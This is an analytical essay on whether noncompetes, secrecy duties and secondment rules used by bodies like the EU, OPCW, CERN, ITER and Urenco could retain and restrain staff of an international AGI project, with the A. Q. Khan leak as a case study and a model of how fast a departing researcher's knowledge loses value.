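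An organisation that keeps secrets may depend on member states to vet its staff, since it has no investigators of its own. Under the ruling in Duberg's case, however, it probably cannot stop employing someone merely because her government doubts her loyalty.

### Who would enforce a noncompete

Suppose several states set up a research organisation in London, and its staff rules bar people from joining a competitor for a year after they leave. An employee probably could not rely on the English doctrine of restraint of trade, because English law would not govern her contract. She could complain to the tribunal, which would check whether the rules allowed the restriction and whether the organisation had applied them fairly.

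The ILO tribunal hears complaints by staff and former staff against their employers, so an employer cannot ask it for an injunction. If the employee ignored the rule and joined a laboratory in San Francisco, the organisation would have to sue her in a national court, most likely in California.

An international organisation that sued in California to enforce a post-employment restriction would give up part of its immunity, because it would usually have to answer counterclaims directly connected with the case. The judge might decline to hear what looks like an internal staff dispute. Even a judge who accepted that the staff rules governed the contract could refuse to enforce a restriction that offends California's public policy. California's ban on noncompetes could therefore defeat the lawsuit even if it did not apply to the contract. A treaty could require member states' courts to enforce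 the restriction, but none of the staff rules discussed here does so.

The organisation could hold back money without going to court, but usually not very much. CERN (2026) tells departing staff that their final payments depend on completing the exit formalities. Under its 2016 rules, staff who resigned normally did not receive an allowance for moving away, which was worth up to five months' basic salary. ITER asks staff who leave within two years to repay half of their installation allowance, which is at most one month's net basic salary. Neither sum would matter much to someone with an offer from a frontier lab.

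### What the rules say about leaving

The organisations differ more on the next job than on secrecy.

| | Limit on the next job | Secrecy and discretion after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Former staff must report work they plan to start within two years, and the institution can forbid it | No end date, except for information that is already public |
| OPCW | None in its confidentiality rules | No end date for the general duty, five years for the personal secrecy agreement |
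| CERN (2016 text) | No specific limit, but a lasting ban on acts that harm CERN | Three years for opinions about how CERN works and for details of its contracts |
| ITER | None in the 2012 staff regulations | No end date |

#### The European Union

The European Union comes closest to a noncompete. Article 16 of its Staff Regulations requires former officials to tell their old institution about any occupation they intend to take up within two years of leaving, according to the European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the Publication of Information Concerning Occupational Activities* (2022). Europe's Rail (2018), an EU research body, states that the duty also covers unpaid work. It applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Information Regarding Occupational Activities of Former Senior Officials* (2025).

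The institution can forbid a job, or allow it with conditions, if it relates to the person's work in their last three years there and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. If the institution does not respond within 30 working days, the job counts as approved. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials also generally may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for.

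Article 16 lets the institution assess the actual job offer, whereas an ordinary noncompete has to describe the forbidden jobs years in advance. The institution could therefore let a researcher teach at a university but stop her from joining a competitor's development team. But she cannot know when she signs up which jobs she will later be allowed to take. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, has written that restrictions on former staff must be necessary and proportionate because the right to work is a fundamental right.

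EU bodies do not always use their power to forbid a job when they should. In 2019 Adam Farkas, the executive director of the European Banking Authority, asked permission to head a lobby group for large banks and other financial firms. The authority approved the move with conditions. The Ombudsman concluded in 2020 that it should have forbidden the job, and that it had been too slow to cut off his access to confidential information once it knew of his plans. The second failure was easier to avoid, because the authority could have cut off his access on its own.

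Enforcement is also weak. The EU can discipline former staff and withhold part of the pension of those already receiving one. That may deter a retired director, but not a 32-year-old engineer who left after three years.

The duty of secrecy in article 17 is closer to a private confidentiality agreement than to the rules for American weapons designers. A declaration for European Parliament staff, reproduced in GUE/NGL's *Form 5.1 Confidentiality Declaration* (2019), confirms that the duty continues after staff leave but does not cover information already accessible to the public.

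#### The chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW checks that countries obey the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit military sites and commercial chemical plants, so they may learn defence secrets and companies' manufacturing methods. The treaty therefore contains detailed secrecy rules.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids staff to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions". Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs. The organisation gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about sites under that state's control. Where possible, staff must store information in a form that does not identify the plant it came from.

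Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for her period of employment and five years afterwards. The general duty of secrecy in the treaty has no end date, but it is unclear how the organisation could enforce it against someone who disclosed confidential information after her personal agreement expired. The question is likely to arise because the OPCW generally limits staff to seven years' service, so inspectors regularly leave.

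The director general can discipline staff who break the rules and, for serious breaches, waive their immunity from national courts. The immunity exists to protect the organisation's work, so it probably doesn't cover leaks, which aren't part of official duties. A waiver means prosecutors don't have to argue this.

Even after a waiver, a leak can be prosecuted only if a country has a law that covers it and a way to bring the person to trial. If a Brazilian inspector learns a German company's process, passes it to a competitor while living in The Hague, and then retires to Brazil, at least one of Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands must have both. In 1995, experts working for the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW were discussing how states could exercise jurisdiction after a waiver. The German company could not recover its losses from the OPCW, because the annex says the organisation is not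 liable for breaches by its staff.

#### CERN, ITER and the atomic energy agency

Under the 2016 text of CERN's rules, former staff must never do anything "morally or materially prejudicial" to the organisation, and the director general decides what counts as prejudicial. For three years after leaving, they also need the director general's written permission to express personal opinions about how CERN operates. A director general might try to use the first rule against someone joining a competitor, though a tribunal could well find it too vague for that. CERN amended its conduct rules in 2023, and the version in force since July 2026 is not public.

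In practice CERN seems to care little where its staff go next. Its exit procedure, *Departure formalities*, updated in August 2026, requires staff to return keys, laptops and radiation badges but mentions no check on their next employer. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. When Tim Berners-Lee left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994, CERN had already put the software for his invention, the World Wide Web, in the public domain.

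The same rules count "know-how" as intellectual property and give CERN all rights to what staff create for it. An AI developer might want a similar clause, but a court enforcing it would still have to separate the employer's knowledge from the employee's own skill.

ITER also exists partly to share technology among its members. An employee can resign with three months' notice, without giving a reason, and could then join a private company trying to build a fusion reactor. *ITER Code of Conduct* (Frentz, 2024) states that her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves and covers information belonging to ITER's members as well as ITER's own.

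ITER's regulations also cover a kind of departure that national employers never face. If a member withdraws from the project, its nationals may lose their jobs. Those who do receive five months' pay if they have served up to five years. They take everything they know back to a government that no longer belongs to the project.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Under the safeguards rules in IAEA (2026), staff may share commercial and industrial secrets only with the director general and colleagues he has authorised. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (IAEA, 1975) kept staff's duty of discretion in force after they left, and the agency's board approved a revised version in 2002.

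The duty did not stop Roger Richter, an American inspector, from going to a US Senate committee to criticise the agency's ability to detect a weapons programme in Iraq. He had resigned in June 1981, days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. A state is unlikely to punish its own citizen for telling its legislators something they wanted to know.

### Staff on loan from a state or company

Many people who work at an international organisation are not its employees. A seconded person works for one body while remaining an employee of another. At ITER, seconded staff stay on the payroll of an employer chosen by their home member's agency. Most of the thousands of physicists who use CERN's machines belong to universities and institutes, and CERN signs a contract of association with them instead of an employment contract.

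| | Directly employed at ITER | Seconded to ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the salary? | ITER | The home employer, sometimes with an allowance from ITER |
| Who sets the disciplinary procedure? | ITER's staff regulations | The agreement between ITER and the member's agency |
| Can she use ITER's appeals process? | Yes | The regulations do not extend it to her |
| What happens when the posting ends? | She needs a new job | She normally still has one |

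Secondment solves part of the enforcement problem. If a British company lends an engineer to an international project, she remains bound by her contract with the company, including its notice period, confidentiality terms and any noncompete. English courts can enforce these terms in the usual way. The company can also offer her a promotion or a pension that the project could not match.

But the company will use these powers for its own benefit. It has good reason to stop her from joining a rival, but much less reason to stop her from using the project's secrets when she comes back. So in addition to an agreement with the engineer, the project would need a promise from the company and a way to check that the company kept it.

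The loyalties of seconded staff can be divided while they still work for the organisation. ITER forbids all staff, including those on secondment, to take instructions from outside authorities. Yet it sends secondees' appraisals to their home agency, and their home employer uses the appraisals to set their pay. Frentz advises managers to be careful about assigning people to deal with a company they came from and will probably return to.

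A home government can have an even stronger hold over staff it seconds, because it can help end their careers at the organisation even if it cannot make them come home. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the United Nations in New York, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983. The UN did not renew his contract when it ended that December, although his managers had praised his work. The UN's administrative tribunal rejected his complaint, reasoning that a secondment could not continue without his government's consent. In 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn that decision.

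### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

The worst known leak from a joint technical project came from Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The machines were developed from the one Gernot Zippe had rebuilt from memory. Centrifuges can also enrich uranium for bombs, so the treaty required common rules on classification and security, and a committee of the three governments supervised the work.

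Urenco was a commercial company and did not have CERN's immunity. National employment and criminal law applied to its staff and contractors, and each country vetted the people who worked on its territory. Immunity therefore doesn't explain any failure to stop or punish a leak.

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch security service cleared him for a limited range of less sensitive information. Within about a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo with his employer's consent, although his clearance did not cover such visits.

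His languages gave him even more access. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He could walk around the plant, and he took documents home to translate. One colleague reportedly saw him making notes in a foreign script and accepted his explanation that he was writing to his family. Frits Veerman, a technician who shared an office with him, noticed secret drawings at his house and warned his superiors. They did not act, and Veerman later lost his job.

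After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. By 1975 the Dutch authorities were suspicious, because Pakistani buyers were asking European companies for specialised centrifuge parts and Khan had asked odd questions at a trade fair. In October FDO moved him away from enrichment work. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so it could watch him.

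On 15 December 1975 Khan flew to Pakistan with his family, apparently for a holiday. He resigned the following March, while still there. He had copied designs for the centrifuges and had a list of around a hundred companies that supplied parts and materials. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the components but could order them from Urenco's own suppliers. A Dutch company sold it thousands of hardened steel tubes. Khan later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

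Dutch prosecutors charged Khan only over letters he had written from Pakistan in 1976 and 1977, asking former colleagues for secret technical details. The letters were much easier to prove than what he had copied at Almelo. A court in Amsterdam did not convict him until 1983, when it tried him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison for attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons, and prosecutors eventually gave up. Even if the conviction had stood, Pakistan would not have handed over the head of its enrichment programme.

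#### Which safeguard failed

Better vetting in 1972 might not have kept Khan out. There is little evidence that he planned to spy when he was hired, and India's nuclear test two years later seems to have led him to approach Bhutto. But the vetting service could have reassessed him when his duties changed.

The most damaging failure was that nobody enforced the Dutch limits on what Khan was allowed to see, which would have kept the best designs from him. His employer ignored them because it needed a translator who knew both German and metallurgy. Moving him to other work in October 1975 was the right response, but it should have happened about a year earlier.

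After A.Q. Khan left the Netherlands, a noncompete would have been useless because his next employer was a government, and a longer prison sentence would have had no effect while he stayed in Pakistan. The Dutch might have stopped him at the airport in December 1975, but only if they had been willing to arrest him on the evidence they had.

Because Urenco was multinational, West Germany's secrets depended on how carefully a subcontractor in Amsterdam followed Dutch clearance rules. Khan obtained a German design through that firm. Germany later had its own leak when Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German centrifuge contractor, sold Iraq secret designs around 1990. He fled to Brazil, whose supreme court refused to extradite him because it considered treason a political offence. He later chose to return, and a German court convicted him in 1999.

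## Whether these tools could hold the staff of an international AI project

Urenco's three governments could not stop one translator from taking home centrifuge designs. A joint AI project would have to guard methods that its staff carry in their heads, against rivals able to make them rich. Anyone who thinks legal restraints could do this has to accept four premises:

1. The project could lawfully impose the restraints.
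2. Someone could enforce them wherever leavers go.
3. They would last until a leaver's knowledge had lost most of its value.
4. Able researchers would still join.

If all four conditions hold, people could resign without handing the project's methods to a competitor. However, meeting one condition makes others harder to meet. A five-year ban on outside work would protect more than a one-year ban, but judges would be less willing to uphold it and researchers less willing to sign it.

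### What the published proposals ask of staff

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest terms. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would pass background checks, work in compartments and accept "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign confidentiality agreements backed by the threat of prison, and noncompete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left. The proposal does not specify how long the noncompete would last or who would enforce it. It suggests Singapore as a neutral site. Courts there apply much the same reasonableness test as in England, so the noncompete might fail unless the consortium had immunity.

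A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), adds security clearances but also calls for the consortium to hire talented people from around the world. Governments designed their clearance systems partly to keep out people with ties to rival states, so the consortium would need a different system.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any economically useful task as well as people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI. The proposal covers voting shares, chips and encrypted model weights in some detail, but its draft treaty contains no terms restraining staff.

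The most detailed rules for individuals are in a draft treaty meant to stop frontier development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Member states would punish restricted research, interview people who used to do it and track where they work. The draft does not set up a joint project, though it mentions one as a possible condition for ending the halt.

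European proposals have a different purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes offering researchers "world-class resources and research autonomy". An earlier version, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, expressed the hope that the project would spur a thriving group of start-ups. A project with that aim should welcome researchers leaving to found companies, which MAGIC would try to prevent.

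### Could a project lawfully impose restraints?

Whether an international AI project could use these tools to keep its researchers depends mainly on who employs them. A treaty organisation like CERN writes its own staff rules, and the European Union's rules already let an institution forbid a former official from taking a particular job in the two years after leaving. If the project instead hires companies, as Forethought proposes, the researchers would remain employees of those companies. Many would work in San Francisco, where California law would void their noncompetes.

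The usual complaint about noncompetes is that employers use them to avoid competition. A government that wants to keep a dangerous method from spreading has a better reason to use them, and legislatures have accepted similar reasons before. For example, Congress bars some former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months. This responds to the possible objection that several governments are abolishing noncompetes because they are unfair to workers, and should not bring them back for their own staff.

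Congress could probably do the same for a joint project and override California law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although Missouri argued that regulating the birds was a matter for the states. But signing a treaty might not be enough. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that some treaties bind American courts only after Congress passes a law to carry them out, and in Britain a treaty can't change domestic law without an Act of Parliament. A project with ten member countries might therefore need legislation in all ten.

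The restraint would also have to be fairly narrow, so the project could not lawfully impose everything that MAGIC's designers might want. A paid, one-year ban on training frontier models has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge in most democracies. A lifetime ban on AI work probably does not, and a general ban on foreign travel would conflict with the right to leave one's country.

### One resignation, four destinations

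Suppose the United States, Britain, France and seven other states set up a project in London as a treaty organisation. Its rules bar staff who leave from working on frontier training for a year, while the project pays their full salaries, and bind them to secrecy for life. A senior researcher who planned the project's latest training run resigns without having copied any files.

| Where she goes | What reaches her under existing law | What a treaty would have to add |
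|---|---|---|
| A company in Paris | The project's staff rules, if a French court agrees to apply them | A duty on members' courts to enforce the rules quickly, and on companies not to give her the forbidden work |
| A start-up in California | A trade secret suit, if the project can prove that she used a secret | A federal law that overrides California's ban on noncompetes |
| A laboratory in a non-member state | Very little while she stays there | Criminal laws that follow members' nationals abroad, and something the host state would lose by hiring her |
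| Public criticism of the project | The duty of secrecy, if she reveals methods | A right to give warnings, and an outside body to hear them |

If she ignores the rules, the project can stop paying her but needs a court's help to do anything more, and the Paris company can easily make up the lost pay.

Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad, though they may refuse if an award offends local public policy. A treaty for a joint project could copy this system but drop the public policy exception for the project's staff rules. The treaty would also have to cover temporary orders, because a one-year restriction would be mostly over by the time a ten-month case ended. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, under which members enforce one another's civil judgments, excludes such orders.

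Putting the duty on the company would be simpler. If member states required a licence for frontier training, they could grant it on the condition that the company keep people who had recently worked on the project off that work. Officials could inspect the team, and a company that broke the condition for even one recruit would risk its whole training programme.

California is a harder case because she could start her own company there, and a new company would have no existing licence to lose. Until Congress acts, the project could sue her only over its secrets, and she has left no record of taking any. But her company would need a lot of computing power, which new companies usually rent. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member states order cloud providers to block training runs above about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Forethought's draft treaty would require the project's approval for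 runs above 10^27. Under either rule, she could start the company but not train a frontier model there.

If a researcher joins a laboratory in a non-member state, her own government could still make that a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to punish its nationals for banned activities anywhere in the world, and a treaty on AI could do the same. As A. Q. Khan's case showed, such laws have little effect on someone who never comes back.

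The host state may be easier to influence than the researcher. Forethought's proposal would give countries outside the project a share of the profits and access to its models if they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty could also require countries that accepted the deal not to hire the project's staff for a year or two. A small country might agree to this, but a state determined to build the world's most powerful AI would not, and such a state would be the project's main concern.

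The draft treaty for a halt goes much further. It would let members respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. These measures target the laboratory and its chips, and would not bring the researcher back.

If she instead tells a newspaper that the project is ignoring dangerous test results, the project's secrecy rules could be used against her when they should not be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would void any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that blocked a protected disclosure, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But the treaty would protect people who report to its own bodies or to a member government, so it would not clearly cover an interview. If those governments were also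 ignoring the results, she would need permission to go public, perhaps after an outside body had failed to answer her within a month.

Even a generous rule would leave a difficult case. To explain her alarm, a researcher might have to say that the project has found a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the usual computing power, which would be an important warning but would also give every competitor a useful hint.

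### Removing the rival employer

A shared ban on outside frontier work would help with the Paris company and the California start-up because inspectors can find a large data centre without monitoring individuals.

A limit on computing power still allows more capable models every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a company that stays just under the limit could after two years train a model that would have needed nine times the limit at the start. A researcher who brought the company techniques four times as efficient as its own would give it about 15 months of progress at that rate. The limit would stop her new employer from using a huge cluster, but it would make her knowledge of how to train models without one more valuable.

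There is some reason to expect research to move in that direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers with a fixed supply of computing power might find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Small runs are hard to police. The halt treaty would require governments to register clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of exactly 16, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two years without being registered.

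For this reason the draft also restricts research. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and the wording covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The drafters think officials could keep track of the key people. They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

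Keeping track of 150 people is feasible. Under the proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview former researchers to check that they had stopped doing research, and the researchers' home governments could send an observer. But an interview detailed enough to show that a researcher is not using a secret method might well reveal the method.

An international AI project's monopoly may not last. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat faced competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and was a private company by 2001. Companies in an AI project's member countries would also ask for exceptions to the monopoly, and any company granted one could hire the project's staff.

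### How fast a leaver's knowledge ages

Employers can usually restrict a leaver for about a year. A simple model shows when that is long enough. Suppose she knows techniques that let a rival reach a given result with *G* times less computing power than it needs today, and that the rival's own efficiency doubles every *d* months. After she has spent *T* months away, her remaining lead is

lead = *G* / 2^(*T*/*d*), but never less than 1.

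A lead of 1 means that she can no longer save the rival anything. The lead disappears after *d* × log₂ *G* months.

If we assume *G* = 4 and *d* = 8, her lead falls from 4 to about 2.4 after six months and 1.4 after twelve, and is gone after sixteen. A one-year restriction would remove most of the advantage, though a rival that then hired her could still save almost a third of its computing power.

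The fourfold lead is only an illustration, but researchers have tried to measure the doubling time. The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and gave a range of five to 14 months. Newer estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four of them and gets efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers learn to match a capability that somebody has already reached, and gets 16 to 60 times a year.

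| Assumed rate of progress | Doubling time | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of Tadepalli's range | 20 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 40 months |
| Tadepalli's central estimate | 9 months | 2.5 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 months | 1.3 | None | 7 months |
| Fast end of MIRI's range | 2 months | None | None | 4 months |

A six-month restriction is more than long enough if the fastest of these estimates is right, but even three years is too short if the slowest is. The rate at which others catch up seems the most relevant measure, because a departing researcher is useful to a new employer only until it could have managed without her. That favours the faster estimates and shorter restrictions. But laboratories catch up partly by hiring each other's staff, so a project that kept its staff would also slow its rivals down.

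The gap between countries gives a rougher check. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. If a non-member's laboratory were seven months behind the project and kept its pace, then before her year was up it would pass the level the project had reached when she left.

The model assumes that everything she knows is a technique that goes out of date, but her judgment about which experiments are worth running may last for decades, longer than any reasonable restriction. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to a study that the halt treaty cites, and at *d* = 8 a lead of that size lasts 23 months. Gernot Zippe's centrifuge also kept its value through a two-year quarantine.

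Other omitted factors make her less of a threat. Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and nobody can memorise a dataset. Some techniques also help only at a large scale. In one comparison Epoch describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with thirty times the computing power. *G* therefore depends on her new employer's computing power as well as her knowledge, so export controls on chips would reduce it.

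If the treaty succeeded in banning frontier research outside the project, rivals would progress more slowly and a departing researcher's knowledge would stay valuable for longer. If rivals' efficiency doubled only every 24 months, a fourfold lead in efficiency would last four years. A one-year restriction that is adequate at today's pace would therefore be too short if the treaty slowed rivals as intended.

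### Would able researchers still join?

The project would ask people to accept clearances, monitored communications, few publications and a year away from their field if they left. Frontier laboratories pay much more and impose much lighter restrictions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year.

A modest number of refusals would undo the benefit of the restraints. Suppose 150 people can lead a frontier training run, as Luan's remark suggests, and 50 of them turn the project down because of its terms. If ten of the 100 who join would normally leave each year, and the restraints halve that number, the project keeps five more people a year. It would need ten years to make up for the 50 it never hired. This comparison slightly overstates the loss, since people who never joined don't know the project's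 later secrets, but they can still build a rival with what they know now.

The best answer to this objection is that the project could offer researchers more computing power. According to Epoch AI, laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments, and it matters more than anything else in determining who can compete at the frontier. A researcher with ten times as many chips can test ideas that researchers elsewhere cannot. Forethought proposes that governments fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to attract companies to the project. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect exclusive resources and reputation to attract people. An ambitious researcher might accept a lot of inconvenience to work on the largest training run in the world. Los Alamos recruited physicists on similar terms, although it did so during a war.

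International control could also appeal to staff. Forethought thinks that some Americans would be reluctant to work for their own government's project, and that foreigners might hesitate to help one country dominate everyone else. Both groups might accept tight security more readily if several democracies shared control. But Forethought's proposal also suggests that allies could pressure Washington by threatening to ban their citizens from American AI projects. A Dutch researcher, for example, might reasonably worry that her government could order her home during a dispute.

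A complete ban on frontier work outside the project would make recruitment easier in one way, because there would be nowhere else to do the work. It would also leave every researcher dependent on a single employer.

 

A researcher who would be barred from working in AI in every member state if her director dismissed her would have a strong reason to keep quiet about a worrying result. Her silence could do more harm than a leak, because a project meant to develop AI carefully depends on junior staff telling managers when something has gone wrong.

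*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected channels for warnings, formal ways to dissent and emergency pauses that technical staff can trigger themselves. These would help if someone other than the project's managers ran the channels and judged complaints of retaliation. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a variation on their single site, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They think the network might be harder to secure. But it would let a researcher who fell out with one director move to another laboratory without leaving the project, and that option would probably retain more people than a noncompete.

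The project could also pay former staff to stay out of dangerous work. The halt treaty proposal cites the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful research. Because those scientists had few other job offers and frontier AI researchers have many, the same approach would cost far more per person, but governments could afford it for a few hundred people.

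### If AI does most of the research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this at OpenAI, where the share of working days on which contributors to the Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026. If this continues, losing any one person might matter less to a project, or it could matter more because a person who leaves could direct thousands of automated researchers elsewhere.

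Tadepalli's model helps to show when each is true. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that neither kind can fully replace the other. However much computing power a laboratory has, its research output cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where *L* is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With the paper's central value of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about six times what the people could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. The ceiling rises in proportion to *L*, so each person counts for more as the machines improve.

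Computing power determines how close a laboratory gets to that ceiling. In the model, if a laboratory has ten researchers, enough computing power to do the work of 1,000 more, and AI that can do 90% of the tasks, hiring an eleventh researcher adds as much research as 22 people working without AI. If it had only enough computing power to do the work of ten more, the eleventh would add only one person's work. The same would be true with the larger amount of computing power once AI could do more than about 99% of the tasks, because the laboratory would then be short of computers rather than people.

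So a researcher who leaves may matter most when AI does most of the research but still needs some people, and her new employer has plenty of chips. The model treats all researchers as equal, which probably understates the danger of losing someone who knows a secret. She could tell a thousand automated researchers which approach works and spare them the search. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit what even millions of automated researchers achieve. People who know how to organise that work might then be the hardest to replace, and their skill would not go out of date in a year.
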